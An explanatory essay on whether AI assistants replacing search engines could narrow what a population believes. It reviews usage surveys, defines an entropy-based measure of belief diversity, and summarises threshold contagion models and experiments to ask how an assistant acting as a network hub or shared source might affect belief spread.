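# Do AI assistants that replace search engines narrow what a population believes, as threshold contagion models would predict?

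## What changes when people ask an AI assistant instead of a search engine

For about twenty-five years, people with a question typed it into a search engine, which pointed them to pages written by other people. Many now ask an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which answers in its own words. These assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from a large body of text how words tend to follow one another and that write an answer by predicting what should come next.

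Some researchers worry that beliefs will grow more alike as a result. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, leave open whether large models will homogenise culture or fragment it. Models could homogenise it, they argue, because a model tends to be most accurate about what is common in its training text and least accurate about what is rare. They also think that designers could build systems to draw out the variety of perspectives in that text. What a population ends up believing also depends on how beliefs spread from person to person, and on whether they need to spread that way at all.

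### How far the shift has gone

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had earlier reported that search usage in ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year before, according to figures from Google's parent company, Alphabet, cited in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two user counts can't be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

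Americans' use of AI assistants is concentrated in two products. Rijo also cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of American prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30%. ChatGPT's share had fallen from 70% as Gemini and others gained on it. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels.

Google has meanwhile moved its search engine in the same direction. Its AI Overviews, short summaries that appear above the links, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users by the company's count, according to PC Gamer's *'AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever'*. AI Mode, a conversational form of search, passed one billion within a year of its debut, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. In that May 2026 announcement, Google also introduced a new search box and a way to ask a follow-up question directly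 from an Overview. Chief executive Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that by July the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience.

Company counts show how many people open a product, but surveys better show what they use it for. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, gives its main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. In the past week, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. More respondents, 57%, had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries, often in a search engine and without looking for them.

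News is a much smaller part of this use. Simon puts weekly use of AI for news at 9% in the six countries with earlier data, up from 3% in 2024. The wider survey in Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found 10%, and only 1% of respondents called an assistant their main source of news. People more often research a topic (24% in Simon's six countries), ask for advice (20%) or ask a factual question (18%). If assistants are already narrowing beliefs, the effect seems more likely to show up in everyday questions about health, money or how things work than in news.

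Whether assistants are replacing search is less clear than the growth figures suggest. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less. Yet Google's queries grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than at any time in five years, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Both can be true because the survey covers what one group says about its own habits, while Google counts everybody's queries. Google also credits its AI features with part of the increase, and a person can read AI answers instead of a list of links without leaving Google. The kind of answer people read matters more to what they believe than which company's site they read it on.

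### From a page of links to one answer

A tenant who wants to know why rents in her city have gone up types a few words into a search engine. The engine selects pages from its index, ranks them and shows her a list of titles with a line or two from each. She opens three and finds a different explanation on each: slow building, investors and interest rates. She then has to decide which to believe, or lose patience and settle for the first. The engine has given her a retrieved answer, meaning existing pages or passages that it selects and ranks.

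With an assistant, the tenant writes a prompt, which is probably more detailed than a search query. Kanchwala reports that queries in AI Mode run about three times as long as traditional searches. She might add that her landlord has just sold the building. The model then writes a reply, called a generated answer, and may do so with or without looking anything up. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first runs a search and places the passages it finds in the model's input. Even then, the tenant reads a new text, whose wording reflects some of those passages and not others.

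With the search engine, the tenant compared the sources herself after seeing the list. The assistant determines which explanations appear, in what order and how confidently they are stated, before she reads anything. Farrell and colleagues similarly distinguish large models from older tools such as library catalogues and internet search, because the models can also reorganise and reconstruct the information they summarise. In Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026), technology analyst Carolina Milanesi says a list of results leaves her feeling "in control as to which answer I take", and that she expects less of that feeling from AI-driven search.

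Search engine rankings already steer people who type the same words towards the same few results, so the contrast with AI assistants is easy to overstate. Sarah Roberts, who directs a research centre on the internet at UCLA, tells Michigan Public that users have never been able to see how the ranking works.

People can still look further after an assistant replies. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who use assistants for news ask follow-up questions. In the same survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an assistant to the original news source, compared with 19% from a search engine. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of people in the countries concerned used assistants for news. The 4% is therefore more than two-fifths of actual users, if their own accounts are accurate. Those who do click through are also more likely than search users to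 say they want to verify what they have read.

Most people use an assistant to save time, not to weigh sources. In Simon's survey, 64% gave a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than elsewhere. But three-quarters of those who had asked factual questions trusted the answers. People who want to save time and trust the answers they get have little reason to compare sources themselves.

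The effect on a whole population is harder to determine, because two features of generated answers work against each other. One model answers hundreds of millions of people, so the same selection of explanations may recur. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which every model gave more uniform information than a Google search. But the model also writes each answer afresh, whereas a newspaper prints one article for all its readers. Answers can vary because prompts differ, word choice is partly random, and some products adjust to the person asking. Google, for example, now lets users in nearly 200 countries and territories connect their email and photos to AI Mode.

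### Hubs and shared sources

Researchers who study how beliefs spread usually model a population as a network, in which each person is a node and a tie joins two people who can influence each other. A hub is a node with far more ties than the others, such as a colleague whom everyone in a large firm knows. An assistant with a billion users looks like a very large hub, which makes it tempting to apply network models here.

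A shared source is one that many people take a belief from directly, rather than from each other. For example, two hundred tenants might each look up the same encyclopedia entry on rents. The entry would affect each tenant the same way even if none of the others had read it.

"Hub" describes a position in a network, and "shared source" describes how people got a belief. An assistant has as many connections as a hub, and it is also a shared source when people take a belief directly from its answers. If the tenant repeats the explanation to her flatmates and they accept it because she did, they got the belief from her, and the assistant is only the first link.

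### Measuring how many beliefs a population holds

Narrowing here means a fall in belief diversity across a population. Belief diversity covers both how many different beliefs people hold and how evenly people are spread across those beliefs. A simple count misses the evenness. If four explanations of high rents are in circulation, the count is four even when nearly everyone holds the same one.

The effective number of beliefs handles this. Write *p* for the share of the population that holds a given belief, and take the sum over all the beliefs:

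effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The expression inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Here it measures how hard it is to predict what a randomly chosen person believes. The exponential converts the entropy into a count of beliefs.

If a quarter of the population holds each of the four explanations, every term −*p* ln *p* is 0.25 × 1.386, or about 0.347. The four terms add up to 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. When beliefs are equally common, the result always equals the number of beliefs. If the shares are instead 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, the large share contributes about 0.138 and each small one about 0.150. The total is 0.588, and exp(0.588) is about 1.8. The population still holds all four beliefs, but it is slightly less diverse than one split evenly between two.

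The result depends on how a researcher sorts beliefs into kinds. "Too few homes" and "planning rules prevent new homes" could count as one explanation or two, so comparisons over time are fair only if the sorting stays fixed. The formula also does not measure whether a belief is true. By this formula, a population that drops three mistaken explanations and keeps the correct one has narrowed, though few people would object to that change.

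Individual variety and population variety can also move in opposite directions. Suppose four towns of equal size each have one newspaper, and each newspaper gives a different explanation of high rents, A, B, C or D. Every reader sees one explanation and believes it, so the effective number for the whole population is 4. Then everyone switches to an assistant whose answer always covers A, B and C. Each person now sees three explanations instead of one, but nobody sees D. If people divide evenly among the remaining three, the effective number falls to 3. If the answer puts A first and 80% of readers accept it, with 10% each accepting B and C, the effective number falls to about 1.9.

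If all the explanations people meet are pooled, with each person weighted equally, the effective number of explanations in the pool is the product of two factors. The first is the effective number in a typical person's own mix (strictly, the exponential of the average entropy), and the second measures how much those mixes differ from person to person. The product falls from 1 × 4 = 4 with the newspapers to 3 × 1 = 3 with the assistant, because each person's mix is three times as varied but everyone now meets the same mix.

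An assistant could also give each user a one-sided explanation but vary it between users, leaving the population's beliefs as varied as before. So researchers can't tell whether beliefs are narrowing just from whether the answers are balanced or one-sided. They also need to know whether users are all seeing the same things and what they believe afterwards.

There are two competing explanations of how assistants could narrow what a population believes. One is threshold contagion, in which each person adopts a belief once enough of their contacts have, and an assistant can start or add to this spread. The other, which averaging models describe, is that each person moves separately towards the one source everybody consults, so beliefs would converge even if users never spoke to each other.

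## How threshold models of contagion work

Sociologists developed threshold models to explain riots, strikes and other events in which people watch what others do before they act. The same models can describe how beliefs spread if people accept a claim only after hearing it from enough others.

### One changed threshold in a crowd of 100

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices with two options, such as whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. Granovetter treated it as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd, so a cautious person waits for the crowd to grow. He thought rumours could work the same way, because some people repeat a story after hearing it once and others need to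 hear it from several people first.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after one person breaks a window, because everyone else will join only if at least two people are already rioting. The average threshold rises by only 0.01. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. He argued that a group's behaviour is poor evidence of what its members were individually inclined to do. By the same reasoning, a population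 may come to share a belief that very few of its members were drawn to at first.

The general rule fits on one line. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

If 60% of people have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when the proportion of people who have joined equals the proportion whose thresholds are at or below that level.

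Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, almost nobody rioted. As he spread them out, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six out of 100, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Some of this sensitivity probably comes from assuming that everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour made the model's outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict.

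In the simplest version, everyone in the square responds equally to everyone else. Granovetter knew this was unrealistic, and he ran simulations in which people were influenced more by friends than by strangers. In the simple version, the whole crowd had rioted. For most of the settings he tried in the simulations, the most common outcome for the same crowd was a single rioter. Who pays attention to whom can therefore matter as much as the thresholds.

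### When one adopter can start a large cascade

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies the threshold rule to a network. Each person looks only at their own contacts and adopts a new belief if at least a share φ of those contacts have adopted it. At the start, only a few people, called seeds, hold the belief. Anyone who adopts it keeps it.

Suppose a tenant has ten contacts and one of them starts telling people that investors are driving up rents. That is a tenth of her contacts, so she adopts the belief only if her φ is 0.1 or less. In general, a single adopter can tip a person with *k* contacts only if

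φ ≤ 1/*k*

Watts calls such people vulnerable. When the seeds are very few and scattered, hardly anyone has two of them as contacts, so the belief has to spread first through vulnerable people. If vulnerable people are isolated from one another, each seed wins over a contact or two and the spread ends. A cascade, a chain of adoptions in which each one pushes more people past their thresholds, can become very large only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network.

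Watts worked out when such a cluster exists. Let *p*ₖ be the share of people who have *k* contacts, ρₖ the probability that a person with *k* contacts is vulnerable, and *z* the average number of contacts. Large cascades are possible when

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) ρₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

The condition above comes from following a randomly chosen tie to the person at one end. A person with many contacts is at the end of many ties, so the chance of reaching someone with *k* contacts is *k* *p*ₖ/*z*. If that person is vulnerable, the belief can spread to their *k* − 1 other contacts; otherwise it stops there. The average number of onward routes per person reached must be greater than one, or the spread shrinks at each step. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by *z* gives the condition.

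If everyone has four contacts, for instance, the left side is 12 times the share of people who are vulnerable, and the right side is 4. More than a third of the population must therefore be willing to adopt a belief that only one of their four contacts holds. If the share is smaller, a belief that starts with one person almost never spreads far.

People who are not vulnerable can still adopt the belief later. Once the vulnerable cluster holds it, many of these people have two, three or four contacts who hold it, which may be enough to meet their thresholds. In Watts's simulations, cascades that took over the vulnerable cluster went on to reach nearly everyone connected to it, directly or through others, even when the cluster was small.

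More contacts don't always help a belief spread. If everyone's threshold φ is 0.18, Watts's formula predicts that large cascades are possible only when people have between about one and six contacts on average. Below that range the network is too fragmented for a belief to spread widely, and above it one adopter is too small a share of a person's contacts to reach the threshold. Just below the upper limit, almost every seed fails, but very rarely one sets off a cascade that covers the network. Watts found one such cascade in 1,000 trials, and the seed that started it was indistinguishable from the others.

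Watts used random networks, in which a person's contacts seldom know each other, because the mathematics is easier. He acknowledged that they are not realistic. In real networks, friends of friends are often friends, which changes how a belief spreads when people need to hear it from more than one person.

### Several sources instead of repeated exposure

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguished how many times a person encounters a belief from how many different people they hear it from. In a simple contagion, contact with one source can be enough, though adoption may take several exposures. If each exposure has probability *P* of succeeding, the chance that a person has adopted after *E* exposures is 1 − (1 − *P*)ᴱ. With *P* at 0.1, ten exposures give a 65% chance of adoption, even if all ten come from the same friend.

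In a complex contagion, a person adopts a belief only after hearing it from at least two distinct sources, however often any one source repeats it. A tenant who asks an assistant the same question five times has had five exposures but, by this definition, only one source. If she then hears the same explanation from her sister, she has two sources, unless she learns that her sister also asked the assistant.

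Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might need several sources:

- **Complementarity.** Some choices are worth more when others make them too. One striker achieves little, and a strike becomes worthwhile as more workers join.
- **Credibility.** A surprising story is more believable when several people tell it, because it is then less likely that one of them made it up. Doctors in a classic study were reluctant to adopt a new medicine until they saw colleagues using it.
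- **Legitimacy.** People who dress or act unusually risk disapproval, and the risk falls as others join them.
- **Emotion.** Excitement builds in a gathering as people respond to each other.

Credibility is the reason that applies most directly to factual beliefs, such as why rents have risen. Legitimacy also matters when holding a belief could lose someone friends. Neither reason applies to many beliefs. Centola and Macy's example of a simple contagion is a football score, which people will pass on after hearing it once. Much of what people ask assistants about is closer to a football score than to a decision to join a strike.

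A threshold can be a number or a share of a person's contacts. If it is a number, contacts who haven't adopted the belief have no effect. A person might believe an urban legend after hearing it from two people, no matter how many others have never mentioned it. If it is a share, each contact who hasn't adopted the belief makes the threshold harder to reach. Centola and Macy give the example of littering, where a resident considers both how many neighbours litter and how many don't. One contact in eight is the same share as six in 48, but a single source is enough only in the first case.

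Both patterns can appear on one website. Centola's *Complex contagions* describes research by Bogdan State and Lada Adamic on what spread across Facebook in 2013. Users typically shared a popular photo after seeing one friend share it, but they changed their profile picture to an equals sign, in support of same-sex marriage, only after seeing several friends do so. Both actions took a few clicks, but the equals sign could start an argument with friends who disagreed. Nearly three million people adopted it within a week, so a behavior can spread quickly even when people need to see it from several sources.

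### Why a threshold of two needs wide bridges

Since the 1970s, sociologists had thought acquaintances were especially good at spreading things. Close friends tend to know the same people, whereas an acquaintance is more likely to connect two otherwise separate circles. Centola and Macy call such a connection a long tie and use a ring of people to show why it may fail to carry a complex contagion.

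Suppose 100 people are numbered around a ring, and each knows the two nearest people on either side, so person 3 knows 1, 2, 4 and 5. Persons 1 and 2 hold a new belief, and everyone else has a threshold of two, meaning they adopt the belief once at least two of their contacts hold it. Person 3 knows both 1 and 2, and adopts it. Person 4 knows 2 and 3, and adopts it next. The belief spreads around the ring in both directions because each person's nearest contacts also know each other.

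A long tie could also connect person 1 to person 50, on the far side. If one source were enough, person 50 would adopt the belief at once, and it would start spreading from there as well. With a threshold of two, person 50 does not adopt it, because they know only one person who holds it.

To get the belief across, three ties are necessary. Ties from 1 and 2 to person 50 give that person two sources. A third tie, from 2 to 51, gives person 51 two sources as well, since 51 also knows 50. After that, 49 and 52 each know two people who have adopted, and the belief spreads locally again. Centola and Macy call the number of ties in such a connection the width of the bridge. For a threshold of *a* sources on the ring, the necessary width is

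*a*(*a* + 1)/2

That is one tie when *a* is 1, three when it is 2 and six when it is 3. Three random long ties will almost never land on two neighbouring people, so a few scattered acquaintances do little to spread the contagion.

Long ties can even hinder the spread of a belief if people give up local ties to make them. If person 2 drops person 4 in favour of someone across the ring, persons 4 and 5 each have only one contact who has adopted the belief, person 3, so it stops spreading in that direction. Neighbouring groups on this ring share exactly the three ties that a threshold of two requires. If each person had ten contacts, neighbouring groups would share fifteen ties, and people could redirect some of them without stopping the spread.

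Centola and Macy then simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, and replaced more and more local ties with random ones. A belief with a threshold of two spread faster with a moderate number of random ties, because there were enough to form a few wide bridges and enough local ties remained for the belief to reach and cross them. When more than about 10% of ties were random, the belief no longer spread. For a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. Every cascade in these simulations reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%.

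### An experiment with health buddies

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the prediction with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each created an anonymous profile, and Centola matched them with six or eight "health buddies". Participants couldn't contact their buddies directly, but when a buddy registered for a new health forum, they received an email inviting them to register too. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so advertising or friends elsewhere could not have influenced the participants.

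Centola randomly assigned people to either clustered networks, where a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies, or random networks, where they mostly were not. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies, so only the pattern of ties differed. He ran six pairs for three weeks each. Each network had 98 to 144 people and started with one seed.

On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random networks, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email from a different buddy than after the first. A third email had a smaller effect, and further ones had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

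This is good evidence that a second source can make a difference, because random assignment rules out the possibility that similar people made friends with each other. But it doesn't show that people need a second source. Each network began with only one seed, so the first person to follow it must have registered after a single email. If everyone had a strict threshold of two, nobody would have registered in any of the 12 networks. The experiment also measured an action, registering for a forum, rather than a belief. People may need less encouragement to accept a claim than to fill in a form, or more if the claim contradicts something they already believe.

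### When some people adopt after one source

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that those early adopters change the theory. They kept the threshold of two, but at each step, a person with only one adopting contact still had a small probability, *q*, of adopting. They compared an intact ring with one that keeps only the ties between immediate neighbours and replaces the others with random long ties. With a strict threshold of two, a contagion could not spread through the whole second network.

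With occasional early adoption, the belief first spreads along the ring from neighbour to neighbour. Once it covers a long stretch, the people there together have many long ties, and eventually two of those ties lead to the same distant person. That person then has two sources, and the belief begins to spread in a new part of the ring. The authors proved that the time to reach everyone grows roughly in line with √*n*/*q*, where *n* is the population size, compared with *n* on the intact ring. For large populations, the network with long ties is therefore faster as long as *q* is well above 1/√*n*, which is one in a thousand for a population of a million.

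In simulations too, long ties need only a little early adoption to spread a belief faster. In a working-paper version of the study, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 people and found that long ties gave faster spread once *q* passed 0.0074. The later version also used real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and Facebook networks at American colleges. With *q* at 0.05, the belief reached 90% of people sooner in every set of networks when a tenth of the ties were randomly redirected. Redirecting ties also sped up the spread when the threshold was half of a person's contacts instead of two contacts.

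Centola and Macy had already simulated thresholds with some randomness, and long ties still hindered contagion. Eckles and colleagues attribute the difference in results to whether people can change their minds. In the earlier simulation, people reconsidered at every step, so someone who adopted a belief early because of one contact would probably soon drop it. In Eckles and colleagues' model, most adopters remain adopters long enough to influence others. That is reasonable for a purchase, which is hard to undo, but beliefs vary more. A person can abandon a half-formed view about rents the next time someone disagrees, and the older result may be a better guide for beliefs like that.

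Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, explain how both results can be right. In their model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability *p*₁ until a person has met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability, *p*₂, from then on. Setting *p*₁ to 0 and *p*₂ to 1 gives the strict threshold, and making them equal gives a simple contagion. Random ties help contagion reach more people, while clustered ties give the same people a second or third source, which raises their chance of adopting from *p*₁ to *p*₂.

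In simulations across the range of possible values, clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population in at most 22% of combinations, mostly those where *p*₁ was close to 0 and *p*₂ close to 1. A gap that large appeared only when *p*₂ was at least about 1.9 times *p*₁, and studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. Centola's experiment had several features that favour clustering, including few contacts per person and an invitation that probably influenced people only briefly.

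The 22% is a share of possible settings, and nobody knows how real beliefs are distributed among them. In a random network where everyone has ten contacts and adopters influence others for one time step, a belief can spread widely without reinforcement once *p*₁ is above about 0.11. If adopters remain influential for five steps, the formula gives a limit of about 0.02. People can repeat a belief for years, so even a small willingness to accept it from one person may be enough to spread it widely. This suggests that beliefs that strictly require several sources are probably the exception, mainly those that are hard to believe or risky to hold.

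### What a cascade does to belief diversity

None of these studies was designed to measure belief diversity, and the basic models are badly suited to it. Everyone apart from the seeds starts with the same belief, or with none, so the effective number of beliefs starts at about 1. It rises to about 1.4 when the new belief has reached 10% of people, and to 2 at 50%. It then falls back to 1 by the end of the cascade, when everyone shares the new belief instead of the old one.

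In this model, everyone starts with the same belief, so a cascade can't reduce diversity below its starting level. Beliefs become more varied while the cascade spreads, and they stay more varied if it stops halfway. To predict a fall in diversity, the model would have to start with several competing beliefs.

If a quarter of the population holds each of the four explanations of high rents, the effective number of explanations is 4. If everyone adopts explanation A, the number falls to 1. If only the people who held B switch to A, the shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the number falls to about 2.8. In this example a threshold cascade narrows beliefs, and the amount depends on where it stops.

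This version needs an extra rule, since adopters in Watts's model never change their minds. One option is that people switch to a rival explanation when a large enough share of their contacts holds it. Suppose everyone has ten contacts and switches when at least six of them hold the same rival explanation. If the four explanations are scattered at random, only about 6% of people have enough contacts who agree to make them switch. Everyone else keeps their current explanation, at least in the first round. A high threshold can therefore preserve variety. Narrowing is more likely when thresholds are low or when one explanation starts with a clear lead.

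Chance can also preserve variety between places. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city where thresholds were evenly spread from 0 to 99%. In just over half of these crowds, either nobody riots because nobody has a threshold of 0%, or one person riots alone because nobody has a threshold of 1%. Other crowds riot on a large scale. Beliefs could vary between towns in the same way if the towns had little contact with each other. If half of the towns adopted a new explanation and half kept the old one, everyone within a town would agree, but the population as a whole would still hold two beliefs.

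### How a tight group keeps a minority belief

Towns don't have to be cut off from each other for this to happen. The economist Stephen Morris showed that when the threshold is a share of contacts, a cascade has difficulty entering a group whose members have most of their contacts within the group. Eckles and colleagues discuss this result in the 2019 version of their study.

Suppose a group of tenants blames planning rules for high rents. Each member has ten contacts, seven inside the group and three outside. Everyone outside comes to blame investors, so 30% of each member's contacts now do. If members switch only when at least 40% of their contacts blame investors, none of them switches, and the group keeps its belief indefinitely. More generally, if φ is the share of contacts needed to make a member switch, a cascade from outside can't enter the group when every member has more than a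 share 1 − φ of their contacts inside it. With φ at 0.4, that means more than 60%.

When people's contacts know each other, their ties can help a belief spread, as in Centola's experiment, or keep it out. A belief gets plenty of reinforcement once it is established among those contacts, but very little before then.

This protection depends on people responding to the share of their contacts who blame investors, rather than the number. If members of the group switch after hearing from any two people, their three outside contacts are enough to change their minds. The protection can also fail if even one member switches early, perhaps after a single persuasive conversation. Each of the seven members who know that person then has four contacts out of ten who blame investors, which meets the threshold of 40%. They switch, and their own contacts in the group soon follow. A group with a higher threshold,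 or with more of its ties inside, could withstand a few early switches.

In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 456 students in China. Groups of about 28 answered three questions about current affairs on a scale from 1 to 99, such as whether economics or politics was the main cause of the US-China trade war. Participants then saw the answers of five others and could revise their own, three times in all. In each group, the researchers identified a minority of seven people whose first answers were far from the majority's. In half of the groups, they made sure that three of the five people whose answers each minority member first saw were also in the minority.

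When minority members saw more of each other, they moved towards the majority more slowly, and the majority moved closer to them than it did in the other groups. In a separate test, showing everyone mainly people with similar opinions made the minority hold on to its views more strongly but reduced its influence on the majority, presumably because fewer people outside the minority saw its answers.

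The experiment supports the idea that contact with like-minded people helps a minority view last, but the experiment ran for only about 20 minutes, and clustering slowed the drift without preventing it. The experiment also can't show that thresholds were responsible. Participants saw the average of the five answers as well as the answers themselves, and could move by a single point on the scale. People who shift part of the way towards the average would also drift more slowly if more of the answers they saw resembled their own.

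## Why threshold models make a hub slow to spread new beliefs

Threshold models mostly predict that a hub as large as an AI assistant will be slow to spread a new belief, though it's natural to expect the opposite. The simplest way to see why is to treat the assistant as a person with a huge number of contacts, who adopts a belief when enough of them have. Real assistants don't adopt their users' beliefs this way, but the simplification shows what the basic models predict about hubs.

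### A hub with 1,000 contacts

Suppose everyone in a city adopts a new explanation of high rents once a fifth of their contacts hold it, so the threshold φ is 0.2. A tenant with five contacts adopts it once one of them holds it, but a hub with 1,000 contacts adopts it only once 200 do.

Chance makes this difference more important. If 10% of the city holds the new explanation and those people are scattered at random, about 41% of people with five contacts know at least one of them, so the share among their contacts is at least 20%. The hub has 1,000 contacts, so the share among them will be close to the city's. About 100 of them will hold the explanation, and almost certainly fewer than 140. The hub therefore has practically no chance of adopting it until the share in the whole city approaches 20%.

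Until the hub adopts the new explanation, it holds back the spread because each of its contacts has one more person around them who hasn't adopted. Once the hub adopts, it speeds up the spread. Any contact of the hub who has five or fewer contacts follows at once, including those who rely on the hub alone. A person with ten contacts needs two adopters and now has one.

This argument assumes that the threshold is a share of contacts. If people adopt a claim after hearing it from any two contacts, the hub needs only two of its 1,000, and it will probably be among the first to adopt. Centola and Macy say urban legends may spread this way. The models therefore predict a slow hub only for beliefs that people hesitate to hold when others around them don't.

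### When a well-connected starting point helps

A hub could still be a good place for a belief to start. Watts found that the best-connected people were far more likely than average to trigger large cascades in sparse networks, but not in dense ones.

The calculation uses the cluster of vulnerable people, those whom a single adopting contact can convert. If the largest such cluster contains a share *S* of the population, a seed with *k* contacts has at least one contact in it with probability

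1 − (1 − *S*)ᵏ

When *S* is 1%, a seed with three contacts has a 3% chance of starting a large cascade, and a seed with 60 contacts has a 45% chance. When *S* is small, the hub's advantage is roughly its number of contacts divided by the average number. In a random network of 10,000 people who average one contact each, the best-connected person has about six or seven. If they average six, the best-connected person has about 17, only about three times the average.

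An assistant would be far above the average in either case. By Watts's formula, it would be an excellent seed wherever large cascades are possible, but only if it already held the new belief. Watts noted that highly connected nodes are unlikely to be vulnerable.

Hubs also make large cascades less likely overall. Watts compared networks with the same average number of contacts and found that those with very unequal numbers were much less vulnerable to a random seed. In an unequal network, many people are easy to convert because they have few contacts, but this also means they have few people to pass the belief on to. Unequal thresholds make large cascades more likely, because a person with a low threshold may also have many contacts.

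In a related model, *Social network structure and the spread of complex contagions* (2022) found that differences in how many contacts individuals had weakened selection both for and against a spreading trait. If beliefs behave similarly, hubs reduce both the advantage of an appealing belief and the disadvantage of an unappealing one.

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, simulated populations of 10,000 people to test whether highly influential people drive changes in opinion. In one network, each person influenced three others on average, and the most influential person influenced 12. In a more unequal network with the same average, the most influential person influenced 119, about 40 times the average. They called such people hyperinfluentials.

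Where the unequal network was barely dense enough for large cascades, hyperinfluentials, the most influential tenth of people, started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. On average, though, their cascades were less successful than those that ordinary people started in the more equal network. The early adopters needed to carry a cascade forward had less influence in the unequal network, so cascades that started well often failed to spread.

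Watts and Dodds concluded that, in most of their simulations, large cascades depended on easily influenced people influencing others like themselves. They deliberately left out media personalities, whose influence doesn't travel through personal relationships. An assistant may be more like a broadcaster than a friend with 119 followers, in which case their simulations apply less to it.

### New ideas from the edge of the network

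In *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery*, Centola (2020) argues that hubs usually adopt unfamiliar ideas late. He compares a senior manager at a very large company, who has hundreds of professional contacts, with a startup manager who has a few dozen. The senior manager probably hears about a new management method first, but almost none of her contacts use it yet, and many people will notice if she adopts it and it fails. The startup manager has less reputation to lose, and a few adopters make up a much larger share of her contacts.

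The method may therefore spread first among groups of moderately connected managers who know each other. The senior manager adopts it once enough of her contacts use it, around the time adoption is accelerating everywhere. Observers then tend to credit her with the acceleration, although her decision was mostly a result of it. Someone who sees a belief spread quickly soon after assistants begin to repeat it could wrongly credit the assistants in the same way.

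Centola and Douglas Guilbeault simulated several models of diffusion on 74 large, real social networks. The best starting points were groups with wide bridges to other parts of the network, and the individual members of those groups weren't especially well connected. Because the spread was simulated, the result shows where a complex contagion would spread well, but not how often beliefs spread that way.

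The other evidence is a study of Chinese social media that compared users with more than 100,000 connections to clusters of regular users. Simple content spread best from the highly connected users. Content that was political or concerned social norms rarely got beyond their direct contacts, and clusters of regular users spread it up to five times farther. This study is closer to the question about beliefs, although the two groups may also differ in what they post and who follows them.

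A hub can also make people aware of an idea without persuading them to accept it. Centola thinks this can backfire, because if people know that everyone has heard of an idea but see that nobody has adopted it, they may conclude that everyone has rejected it. His example is Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles. An assistant seems less likely to cause this problem because its answers are private, so users don't know who else has read about the idea.

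Centola makes an exception for beliefs that fit what a community already thinks. People accept these easily, often from one source, so a hub can spread them very well. His argument therefore predicts that a hub will spread claims that contradict common opinion more slowly than claims that confirm it.

### When the hub adopts first

The delay disappears if somebody persuades the hub at the start, as health campaigns often try to do by recruiting popular people. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) find in *The Influence “Paradox”* that the belief can still spread less than hoped. They argue that the more a network's ties are concentrated on a few people, the less a belief or behaviour spreads from those people, especially if others need to see it from several contacts before adopting it.

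In the basic simulation, 100 people had seven contacts on average and a threshold of 15%. When the ten best-connected people adopted first, the behaviour reached everyone in a random network but only slightly more than half of the people in a scale-free network, where a few people have very many ties and most have few. The gap between the networks was smaller when the first ten adopters were chosen at random.

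Hsiao and Christakis attribute the result to hubs reaching many people at once but giving each of them only one source. If most ties lead to hubs, the hubs' followers have few ties to each other and can't supply the other sources each of them needs before adopting. Hsiao and Christakis also considered whether hubs waste their influence by mostly reaching other hubs. In their simulations, however, concentrating the ties made hubs less likely to know each other, and the behaviour spread less as a result.

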